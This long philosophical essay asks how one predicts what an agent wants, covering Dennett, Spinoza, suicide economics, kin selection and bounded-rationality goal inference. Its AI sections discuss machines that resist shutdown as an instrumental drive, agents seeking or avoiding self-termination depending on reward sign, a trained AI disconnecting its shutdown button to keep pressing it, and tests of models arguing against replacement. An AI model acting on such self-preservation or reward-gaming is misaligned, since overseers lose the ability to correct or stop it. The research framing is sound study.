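To predict what an agent will do, we must ascribe desires to it as well as beliefs. If Joe believes that Sarah's party is on Wednesday, we can predict that he will be there only if we also think he wants to go. Dennett starts by ascribing a desire to survive and asks for "special stories" to explain any harmful desires. Often these stories are ordinary. Someone may want a painful operation, for example, because they want to get well and believe that it will help. It is less obvious that every wish to die comes from ordinary desires in this way, or that a predictor should refuse to ascribe one that doesn't.

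### Spinoza's proof that nothing destroys itself

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that a wish to die could never come from a person's own nature. His *Ethics* (1677) is laid out like a geometry textbook, with definitions, numbered propositions and proofs, and in Part III he tries to prove that everything strives to keep existing.

Spinoza's Proposition 4 is that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He calls this self-evident, because the definition of a thing affirms what the thing is. As long as we consider only the thing itself, we will find nothing in it that could destroy it. In Proposition 5, he adds that if one thing can destroy another, the two can't exist together in the same object, since that object would contain the means of its own destruction. He concludes in Proposition 6 that everything, so far as it depends on itself, strives to persist.

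Spinoza holds that a thing's striving to continue existing has no time limit, because a thing whose nature limited how long it could exist would cause its own end. In Part IV he also says that nobody wishes to preserve their existence for the sake of anything else. He therefore treats the desire to survive as basic, as Dennett does, but allows no exceptions.

Spinoza gives three explanations for why people take their own lives. Another person may physically force them. They may choose death to escape something worse, as the Roman philosopher Seneca did when a tyrant ordered him to die. Or hidden external causes may so disorder a man's imagination and body that he takes on a nature contrary to the one he had before. Spinoza says that a man could no more try to stop existing from the necessity of his own nature than something could come from nothing.

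The proof is not convincing, because the definition of a thing can include how it ends. Dennett remarks in 1971 that designers sometimes make a system malfunction after a certain time, so that in one sense breaking down is part of its proper functioning. A full description of such a system would have to include what destroys it. Spinoza could reply that the designer is an external cause, but the designer equally causes everything else the system does, so this reply would leave the system with no nature of its own. The step to proposition 6 is also doubtful, since a pebble may contain nothing that would destroy it and yet do nothing to keep itself in existence.

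Even a sound proof would help a predictor only a little. Seneca chose death as the lesser evil, so his desire for it was derived from other desires, and anyone who knew his situation could have predicted his choice from what he believed and wanted. Spinoza's strict rule therefore excludes only a basic desire for death, one that serves no further purpose. If someone seems to have such a desire, Spinoza can always say that a hidden external cause must have changed them, so no counterexample can refute the rule. But if the desire is the only sign of that change, the predictor learns of the change too late to predict the desire.

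### Whether a wish to die is irrational

David Hume denied that a desire can be contrary to reason in itself. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that we can call a desire or emotion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Otherwise the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". By this test, a man makes no mistake of reasoning if he would rather let the whole world perish than suffer a scratched finger, or if he chooses his own "total ruin" to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort.

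Stich disagrees, at least about Jones, the successful and healthy writer who wants to die. He calls Jones's desire "simply irrational" and compares it with that of Smith, who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but eats a chocolate bar anyway. Stich also describes Brown, who collects spiders, though they are worth no money and he doesn't find them pretty. Brown spends his holiday in the Nevada desert, in heat he dislikes, looking for a species that he lacks. He isn't irrational, but it would be strange to say that he *ought* to want that spider. Stich objects that Dennett's ideal agents have all the desires they ought to have and no others. If so, a predictor can't say that Jones wants to die, or even that Brown wants the spider.

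The case of Brown is the more damaging for Dennett, since most of what people want is like the spider in that no theory of rationality could tell us to expect it. Dennett answers in *True Believers* that language lets us ascribe many desires that nobody could ascribe without it. His example is an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. We ascribe a desire this specific because the customer says so, and Dennett calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what they want. So Brown can tell us about the spider, and by the same rule, when Jones says that he wants to die, we have the best possible reason to believe him.

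Dennett adds that words can be more definite than the desires behind them. If a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number the customer gives will be more exact than what he wanted. Similarly, a person who says "I want to die" may want above all for some suffering to stop, and might want to live if it did. A predictor should therefore take the statement seriously without assuming that it fully describes what the person wants. Discounting it, as the strict reading of the survival assumption requires, would be the worst mistake. The World Health Organization lists as a common myth the idea that people who talk about suicide don't mean it.

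Stich does not identify a rule that Jones has broken, either in his story about Jones or in his verdict on him. If a person believes both *p* and not-*p*, one of the beliefs must be false. Someone who wants to die and also wants to see a friend next month can't have both, but neither desire is false, and people constantly have to give up one thing they want for another.

Decision theory does require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could spend all their time and energy travelling in a circle without ever reaching a city they want to stay in. An agent that preferred its own destruction to everything else would have unusual but consistent preferences.

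A wish to die is an exception to the generalization that agents want to survive, but it does not by itself break a rule of rationality. It can still be unreasonable in the ways Hume allows, for example when it rests on a false belief. A person in despair may be convinced that their family would be better off without them when the family would be devastated. Someone who learns of this belief may be able to correct it.

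Dennett can still call wanting to die irrational in his own sense of the word, because one of his principles is that a system's desires are those it ought to have "given its biological needs". This principle makes wanting to survive part of the definition of a rational agent, but it relies on biology for the claim that living things need to survive and want what they need.

### What natural selection favours

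Biology only partly supports crediting an animal with a wish to survive, because natural selection favours genes that spread, and the animal's survival matters only so far as it helps them spread. Dennett acknowledges in a footnote to the 1971 paper that selection acts directly on genes, and favours a gene because it gives its bearer a certain design. But that design need not keep the bearer alive.

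A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of its abdomen. The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour such behaviour. A gene for helping a relative at one's own expense tends to spread if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring that the helper loses, b is the number that the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of the gene. Full siblings in most animals have an r of ½, so an act that costs the helper one offspring must gain its sibling more than two. A worker bee seldom has offspring of its own, so c is close to zero. Even a small benefit to the queen's brood is enough to outweigh it.

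A predictor who expected the bee to avoid whatever would kill it would be wrong. But this doesn't show that the bee wants to die. The predictor can ascribe a desire to drive off the intruder and no belief at all about what stinging will do to the bee. The survival assumption, which denies only that the agent *desires* its own destruction, then holds even on its strict reading, but it no longer supports the forecast. To get from the assumption to a forecast of caution, the predictor also has to assume that the agent recognizes the danger and that it wants nothing else more. (Recognizing a danger may not be enough. *True Believers* opens with Somerset Maugham's tale of a servant who meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. Decision theorists have a harder version, Death in Damascus, in which the victim knows that Death has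 predicted the escape.)

Some ants sacrifice themselves when no enemy is present. Adam Tofilski and colleagues reported in 2008 that in the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, a few workers stay outside each evening to finish hiding the nest entrance with sand, and most of them don't survive the night. A traveller who knew what the colony needed could predict that some workers would stay out, but one who knew only what a single worker needed to survive would expect it to go inside with the others.

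The travellers on the distant planet work out the creatures' goals from their needs "for survival and propagation". A solitary animal normally has to survive in order to propagate, so the two needs support the same forecasts. For sterile workers they support different forecasts, and the travellers would have to find out how the creatures reproduce before deciding whose survival to base their forecasts on. If the creatures are like bees or ants, the travellers will do better to ask which relatives benefit from a response than whether it helps to propagate "the species", as Dennett put it in 1971.

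An animal's behaviour may even serve the goal of another species. Dennett begins *Breaking the Spell* (2006) with an ant that climbs a blade of grass, falls, and climbs again. The ant gains nothing from the climb. Its brain has been infected by a parasite called the lancet fluke, which can complete its life cycle only in the gut of a grazing animal such as a sheep or a cow. An ant at the top of a blade of grass is more likely to be eaten by one.

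Anyone who ascribes to this ant the beliefs and desires it ought to have will predict that it will go home to its nest. The fluke needs the ant to be on the grass when the sheep are feeding, so a better prediction is that the ant will be there. This reasoning looks like the intentional stance applied to the parasite, and it works because selection has shaped the fluke's effect on ants as it has shaped the sting of a bee. But it depends on knowing that the parasite is there and what it does, which nobody could work out by thinking about ants. That is knowledge of how the system works, so it belongs to the design stance.

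The infected ant fits Spinoza's third explanation well, since an external cause, the fluke, has altered its body and given it a nature contrary to its former one. A biologist can look for the fluke before the ant starts to climb, so citing it is more than an excuse for a failed forecast. The bee doesn't fit, because its sting and its readiness to sting are as much a part of its nature as its wings.

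### People who give up their lives

Kinship can explain why a parent would die for a child, but people also risk their lives for strangers. Someone who goes into a burning house to rescue a neighbour usually wants to come out alive. Like the bee, the rescuer fits even the strict reading of the survival assumption, but the rescuer knows the danger and the bee doesn't. To predict the rescue, we need to know how much the rescuer cares about the neighbour and how dangerous the fire looks. Dennett's basic desires are only a starting point, and he doesn't say how much weight survival should have against the others.

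Jones is different, because he does want to die. The economists Daniel Hamermesh and Neal Soss, in *An Economic Theory of Suicide* (1974), tried to account for suicide with the tools that economists use for saving and spending. In their model, a person of a given age adds up the satisfaction to be had from each remaining year. Later years count for less, and each year counts in proportion to the chance of living to see it. Call this total Z. A further term, b, represents how strongly the person is attached to life for its own sake, and differs from one person to another. The model predicts suicide when

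Z + b = 0

that is, when nothing is left on the side of living. Satisfaction depends on income, and keeping oneself going becomes more costly with age, so Hamermesh and Soss expected suicide rates to rise with age and to fall as income rises. They found broad support for both predictions in figures from the United States and other developed countries.

In this model, the desire to survive is partly derived from other desires. People want to live for what the years will bring, and b represents whatever wish to live is left over. This gives a definite form to the "special story" that Dennett asks for, and the same assumptions explain why most people want to live and why some do not. The model can help explain how suicide rates differ between groups, but it is much weaker as an account of what any one person is thinking. The World Health Organization notes that many suicides happen impulsively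 in moments of crisis, when people are least able to estimate what the rest of their lives will be like.

The calculation also leaves out the value of keeping options open. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck point out that death is irreversible and the future is uncertain. Someone who goes on living keeps open the possibility that things will improve, which should count in favour of living even when the outlook is bleak. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide, though a person in a crisis tends to assume that the future will be like the present.

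The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. A predictor who knows nothing about a person can forecast that they will not take their own life in the coming year and be right more than 99.9% of the time. The survival assumption is therefore a very reliable default for people, though the forecast's score depends on whether the predictor says "never" or "almost never". But the average is no guide to someone who, like Jones, has said that he wants to die, and the forecast matters most in such cases. The predictor has to give up the default as soon as there is evidence about the individual.

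### Survival as a means to something else

Since the chess computer has no ancestors, selection can't have given it a wish to live. Omohundro argues that sufficiently capable machines would acquire one anyway. In his talk, he imagines a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone switches it off or destroys it, it will play no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. It will therefore act to prevent this, even though it neither fears death nor values its own existence.

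This applies Dennett's rule for derived desires to survival. It also reverses Spinoza's claim that nobody wishes to exist for the sake of anything else, because the chess robot wishes to exist only as a means to another goal.

The two kinds of desire lead to different forecasts. An agent with a basic desire to survive will want to survive whatever happens to its other goals. If the chess robot learned that a newer machine would replace it and play more and better chess, it would lose its reason to survive, provided that it wants chess to be played and doesn't care who plays it. The derived desire also depends on the robot's ability to reason about its own future. A 1971 chess computer chooses only among legal moves, none of which would stop anyone from pulling the plug. It has the goal of checkmate, but it can't work out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal.

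So the argument depends on a modest form of the logic assumption. The robot must conclude that it can't play if it no longer exists, but it need not be logically omniscient. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A predictor should therefore expect a capable machine to protect itself if its goal requires it to keep working, but should first find out what the goal is and whether the designers have done anything to prevent self-protection.

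### An agent whose attitude depends on a minus sign

With some goals, the same kind of reasoning leads an agent to end its own existence. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealized reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less.

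Martin and colleagues say that the agent dies when the environment returns nothing. The agent chooses each action based on what it has received so far, so if nothing arrives, it can't act again. They prove that for an agent that maximizes its rewards, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. No designer has to choose the 0, because it is what the agent gets when the rewards stop.

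Suppose that each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and that the agent gets +1 at every step for as long as it exists. Going on is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

while ending is worth 0, so the agent goes on. If it gets −1 at every step instead, going on is worth −10. Ending is still worth 0, so the agent will end its existence if it can. (Martin and colleagues also divide by the total of the discounts, which turns 10 and −10 into 1 and −1 but leaves the choices the same.) They prove the general result for an agent that knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than nothing, it avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks it.

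This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward, or subtracting it, normally makes no difference to what a reward maximizer does. Suppose the agent can live in one way that brings 1 at each step or in another that brings 0.5, and the designer then lowers every reward by 2:

| | Value with the original rewards | Value with every reward lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First way of living | 10 | −10 |
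| Second way of living | 5 | −15 |
| Ending | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers the first way of living to the second in both columns. But ending is the worst option in one column and the best in the other, because lowering the rewards has no effect on an agent that no longer receives any. If the designer also set the reward for being dead to −2 at each step, ending would be worth −20 and the original order would return.

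An agent with the first set of rewards in the table and an agent with the second will behave identically as long as neither can end its own existence. A predictor could watch either of them for years, forecast every choice correctly, and still not know what it would do if it could switch itself off. Dennett's method of reading desires from behaviour would not answer the question, and there is no evolutionary history to settle it.

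Rewards may also change over time. Suppose an agent expects −1 for a number of steps and then +1 for ever. With a discount of 0.9, it will accept six bad steps, because continuing is worth about 0.6, but not seven, because continuing is then worth about −0.4. With a discount of 0.99, it will accept 68. The predictor therefore has to know how patient the agent is as well as what it wants. Hamermesh and Soss used the same comparison with zero for people, but it is a theorem for this agent and only a conjecture for people, one that leaves out a good deal.

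An agent that wants to survive may also misjudge the danger. Martin and colleagues study an ideal learner called AIXI, which doesn't know its environment but can learn any environment that a computer could simulate. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Imagine a simpler learner that starts by giving even odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. After it has survived 20 steps, it will put the chance that the world is dangerous at

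0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 11%

even if the dangerous world is the real one. Only its own death would count decisively against the safe world, and it can't learn from that. AIXI's estimate of the danger tends towards zero in the same way on the course that it actually takes. A predictor who credited it with a wish to survive and an accurate idea of the risks would expect too much caution. Martin and colleagues add that their ideal agents are impossible to compute, and that the ones people build may behave differently.

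### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose that developers build AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such an AI could reach its own off switch, it would press the switch and do no further harm. To make it useful, people would prevent it from shutting down until it had done some work for them, which would give it a reason to do the work.

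The intentional stance works well for this agent. A predictor who knows its goal will expect it to do its tasks and then switch itself off, and will rely on the logic assumption as much as with the chess robot. But the survival assumption, even as a default, would always give the wrong forecast. Someone who saw the AI only while it was working might think it valued the work for its own sake.

Goldstein and Robinson also notice that an agent whose goal is to cease to exist can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because, as Descartes argued, an agent that thinks must exist. If it is rational, it can always tell that it has not yet succeeded. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can wrongly believe that it has done so, and may keep counting them in case it has made a mistake.

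It may be hard to make sure that an AI has the goal of shutting down. For example, Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI rewarded in training for pressing a shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button and not about shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. During training, it would behave just like an AI that wants to shut down, even though it needs to survive to achieve its goal. As a possible remedy, Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues, which build the goal of shutting down more deeply into how the agent learns.

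An agent that doesn't care whether it continues may be harder to build than one that wants to live or one that wants to end. In the worked example, the agent is indifferent only if going on is worth exactly 0, and any change in that value would give it a preference. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. A predictor would therefore be unwise to assume that a capable artificial agent has no preference about its own future, but it can't tell which preference the agent has from the fact that the agent is rational.

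Researchers test current language models for resistance to shutdown. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines this as using practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of a transition or the money already spent, to argue against switching off or replacing an AI system. An adviser with no stake in the matter might raise the same objections. To tell whether a model's objections reflect a wish to survive, a predictor could ask it about replacing ordinary software in the same circumstances and see whether it objects as strongly.

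## Working out what an agent with limited time and memory will do

After ascribing beliefs and desires to an agent, a predictor must still work out which act those beliefs and desires favour. The predictor also has limited time and memory, so this step can go wrong even if the earlier ones were correct. Dennett concedes, for example, that someone predicting a chess computer's move can fail by being a worse player than the computer.

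### Predicting the win but not the moves

A club player facing a modern chess program can be almost certain that it will win without knowing what it will play on move twenty. Elo ratings allow similar forecasts from past results, without analyzing any particular move. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half. To predict the program's moves, the club player would have to find them, and anyone who could do that could play as well as the program.

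*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a limited agent in much the same way, by its results rather than by how it achieves them. The definition uses two numbers. One is a failure rate, which limits how far the agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall below an ideal agent's. The other is the greatest depth of goal (roughly, how many sub-goals the agent must string together) for which that limit holds. If the ideal agent reaches a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

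The logic assumption has the same limitation. Knowing that an agent's answer will be right doesn't help us predict the answer unless we can work it out ourselves. If we offered a logically omniscient agent an even bet on whether the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰ is odd or even, we could be sure that it would win, but we would have no idea which side it would take, because nobody has the means to compute that digit.

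The club player can still predict some moves. For example, the program will probably win a queen if it can do so safely. But when the best move is hard to find, the player needs a way to spread confidence over several candidates.

### The exponential choice rule

The usual way to do this is to make the probability of an act proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In full,

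P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [exp(β × U(a)) + exp(β × U(b)) + …]

where U(a) measures how good act a is for the agent, and the sum below the line covers every act open to it. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the agent picks better acts over worse ones. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the rule to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Researchers also call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality.

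Suppose an agent can choose among three acts with utilities of 10, 8 and 0. With β at 0.5, the powers are 5, 4 and 0, so the acts have weights of 148.4, 54.6 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 204, gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Other values of β give other forecasts:

| β | Act worth 10 | Act worth 8 | Act worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
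| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. One act is exp(β × the difference in their utilities) times as likely as another, so only differences in utility matter. Every act has some chance of being chosen, but acts with lower utility are less likely.

Researchers also use the rule to infer goals from acts, which they call inverse planning. Suppose goal A gives the three acts utilities of 10, 8 and 0, goal B gives them 0, 8 and 10, and a watcher thinks the two goals equally likely. With β at 0.5, an agent with goal A is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely to choose the first act as an agent with goal B, so a watcher who sees that act can be more than 99% sure of goal A. The middle act is equally likely under either goal, so seeing it doesn't help the watcher tell them apart. *Adaptive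 Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the rule this way, with the estimated costs of plans in place of utilities.

The rule doesn't help a predictor who misjudges the utilities. Suppose the club player rates three of the program's possible moves at 10, 8 and 0, but has overlooked a deep combination that makes the move rated 8 the best. The program will play that move, but with β at 1, the club player gives it a 12% chance. If the club player raises β to 2 because the program is so strong, the chance drops to 2%. Assuming that the agent is more reliable makes the forecast depend more on the predictor's own judgment of what is best.

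### Errors that are not noise

Under the exponential rule, mistakes are random slips that become rarer the more utility they lose. If we multiply the three utilities by ten and keep β at 0.5, the chance of choosing the second-best act falls from 27% to about 1 in 22,000. People do take more care when more is at stake, but care doesn't prevent every mistake. Stich's safety engineer Oscar needed a theorem that nobody had yet proved, so more care would not have helped him. Yet because an explosion was at stake, the rule would have given his decision to go ahead a probability close to zero.

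In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue that human departures from the best action are mostly systematic. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person prefers smoking to quitting. The observer can then correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, but can't reliably predict whether they would sign up for a course on quitting.

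The exponential rule also does not account for how hard it is to work out an act's value. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the way is easy to find, but settles for the blue star in a maze where finding the way takes a harder search. The best route to the orange star is equally long in both mazes, so the rule gives the same prediction for both.

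Under this rule, the utility of an act includes everything the act leads to, so the predictor must work out the best plan for every goal the agent might have before watching it do anything. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that this is intractable outside the simplest problems.

### Agents who plan only part of the way

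Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model the limit itself. Their agent searches ahead through a limited number of possible situations, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The limit for each search is random, and very long searches are unlikely. The agent still uses the exponential rule, but to choose which situation to consider next during the search. The predictor also does less work, because it needs to extend an imagined plan only when the agent reaches the end of it.

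The researchers tested the model on a puzzle in which an agent crosses a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems lie behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so a short-sighted agent may use its key on the first of two doors and get stuck. Eight people watched ten journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged at intervals which gem the agent wanted. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exponential rule's correlation was only 0.51, even though the researchers gave that method the agent's path in advance.

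The pilot study was small, with eight people, but the methods also differed greatly in how much computing they needed. In a separate test on the same puzzle, the partial planner examined about 2,100 situations. The exponential-rule method examined 250,000 and still did no better than guessing among the three gems. With the path supplied in advance, it identified the right gem 80% of the time by the three-quarter point of the journey, against 74% for the partial planner, so its poor result was largely due to the difficulty of computing the utilities. The partial planner also identified the right gem 79% of the time at the same point in journeys that five real people made through the maze.

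*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) covers mistakes that come from confused goals and slips in carrying out a plan, as well as from short-sightedness. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and produces "paer". People see at once that the agent meant "pear", but the exponential rule favours "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In another, an agent wastes a key on the first door to the red gem and can no longer get the gem. People still conclude that the agent wants the red gem, while the exponential rule shifts towards the yellow gem, the only one that the agent can reach without a key.

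The new model's judgments correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people across 16 journeys in the maze, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people across 16 block-stacking episodes. The exponential rule did slightly better on slips of action in the maze, which are the kind of mistake it describes. It also did well on short-sighted plans with the blocks, perhaps because the agent could correct those in a move or two. Because the researchers designed the agents' mistakes, these correlations are evidence about how people use the intentional stance and show much less about how people act.

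*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar division for robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations. It allows for bounded rationality both in the choice of a plan and in the movements that carry it out.

### False beliefs and changing preferences

An agent may also plan well from a false belief, or make a plan that it later abandons. Evans and colleagues model both. For abandoned plans they use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1, an agent offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, it values them at about $3.20 and $3.40, and prefers to wait for the $110. But on day 30 it changes its mind and takes the $100. An agent that instead multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay makes the same choice however far off the two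 rewards are.

In the study's main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her route suits neither goal, since another branch of the doughnut shop was nearer to where she started. She wanted the café at first and didn't foresee that she would give in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A predictor who treats mistakes as noise would see both routes as unusually bad slips.

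Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these routes. The 120 people who knew that the agent had preferred the café before gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who lacked this background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open. The model's three most likely explanations matched theirs.

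In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54% thought it preferred the café, and the model gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. With so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. But if people had assumed that the agent preferred what it chose more often, most would have said doughnuts.

### Estimating how far an agent looks ahead

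Jacob and colleagues infer an agent's computing time along with its goals. Their method applies to any procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. A predictor can run such a procedure once, up to the longest time limit, and see from its intermediate answers what an agent with each shorter limit would have done.

The gain varied widely between tasks. In mazes with five simulated agents, which looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the method predicted 44% of the next moves and the exponential rule predicted 20%, but the researchers had generated those moves from their own model. They also used records of nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out. With players grouped by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the exponential rule 83.9%. For human chess moves, the method's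 accuracy was 44.17%, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. The estimated budgets still made sense, since the weakest players in the colour game seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the description.

Jacob and colleagues fit a range of budgets to each agent or group. More recent work lets foresight depend on the situation in front of the agent. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, combine several planners that want the same things but look different distances ahead, and estimate from the situation how much weight each should have. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, and tested each method on episodes it had not seen:

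| Share of next actions predicted | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the planners' foresight improved predictions, and letting it vary improved them further. Near a vehicle, where the danger was greater, pedestrians' behaviour matched planners with shorter foresight and drivers' behaviour matched planners with longer foresight, although the estimates for drivers varied a lot between training runs.

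Plain imitation, which learns what people do in each situation without ascribing goals to them, predicted the next action best. The intentional stance therefore isn't always the best way to predict an agent whose past behaviour has been recorded. But when Kim and colleagues ran the models through whole episodes, theirs came slightly closer than imitation to people's success rates. Knowing what someone wants should help most when circumstances change, but the test episodes came from the same two tasks as the training data.

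Other recent projects help the predictor choose a model or collect better evidence. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that selects which beliefs, goals and other mental states to include for a given question, then adjusts the model as needed. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how to find situations where an agent's behaviour would reveal the most about its limits.

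### What mistakes can reveal

An agent that is still learning may make early choices that do not reflect what it wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a predictor can infer about such an agent. They begin with a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, a predictor can find the learner's favourite action by assuming it is the last one the learner took. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the other actions.

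The predictor can do better with a learner that settles into the exponential rule, provided that it knows β. An agent's mistakes can be useful evidence about its utilities, but only if the predictor knows what kind of mistakes they are. In the example with three acts, an agent with β at 0.5 chooses the best act 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 by 0.5 gives about 2, which is the difference between their utilities. A flawless agent would have chosen the best act every time, so the predictor could not have worked out this difference from its choices.

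### Agents with limited memory

An agent that forgets may behave oddly even if it plans perfectly. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate an agent that must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At each step it has a fixed chance of losing each memory of what it saw, and it does the best it can with the memories it has left. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the right place. With a 40% chance of forgetting, it spends longer looking. At 70%, it sets off, forgets and goes back to check. If it forgets everything immediately, it guesses without looking, because looking would waste time.

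A predictor can estimate the rate of forgetting from this behaviour. In the simulations, the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. The method sometimes needed time to distinguish similar rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, because they can lead to the same actions. Zhu and colleagues gave the predictor a full description of the maze and of how memory decays, and they did not test the method on people, so it is unclear how well the method would work on human forgetting.

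*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) examines limited memory in a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett. An observer ascribes to a system a goal and a belief about its environment. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal if the belief were true. Any system that doesn't behave randomly meets this weak requirement, because the observer can always say that the system believes it would fail if it did anything else.

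For an agent with unlimited memory, the observer can carry a permissible ascription forward by using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to update the agent's beliefs on each new piece of evidence. The agent must also reason as though it has not yet succeeded, because if it has, nothing it does now matters.

With limited memory, this can fail. McGregor and colleagues use a version of a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form, the driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but the exits look the same and the driver can't remember passing one. A driver who always turns off will leave too early, and one who never turns off will miss both exits. Tossing a coin at each exit gives a one in four chance of getting home, the best this driver can do. McGregor and colleagues show that no ascription of beliefs and a goal to such a driver will update in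 the way described. Their proof that updating works assumes that an agent can switch strategies after a particular series of events, but the driver can't remember the series.

Even a predictor who knew everything about the driver except how the coin would land could only give even odds at each exit. Using the exponential rule would lead the predictor to misinterpret those odds. The rule gives two acts the same probability only if the agent values them equally or has β = 0, but this driver badly wants to get home and is using the best available strategy.

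The framework is less suited to failures of logic. Like the possible-worlds picture of belief, it can't describe someone such as Joe, who knew about the cartons of eggs but had not done the multiplication. McGregor and colleagues suspect that accounting for such errors and delays would require substantial additions to the framework.

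## Choosing between "never" and "almost never"

The exponential choice rule gives every act some chance, however badly it would serve the agent, while a predictor who holds the logic and survival assumptions strictly gives some acts none. Saying "never" rather than "once in 10,000 cases" usually makes little difference, but if the act does happen, a predictor who said "never" may have no way to keep making predictions.

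### When the impossible act happens

Dennett's mouse has a cat to its left and cheese to its right. Suppose the predictor thinks the mouse is 70% likely to be hungry and go right, and 30% likely not to be hungry and stay put. The mouse then walks up to the cat, although on the strict reading a mouse never does this, hungry or not.

To revise the two probabilities, the predictor uses Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

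P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

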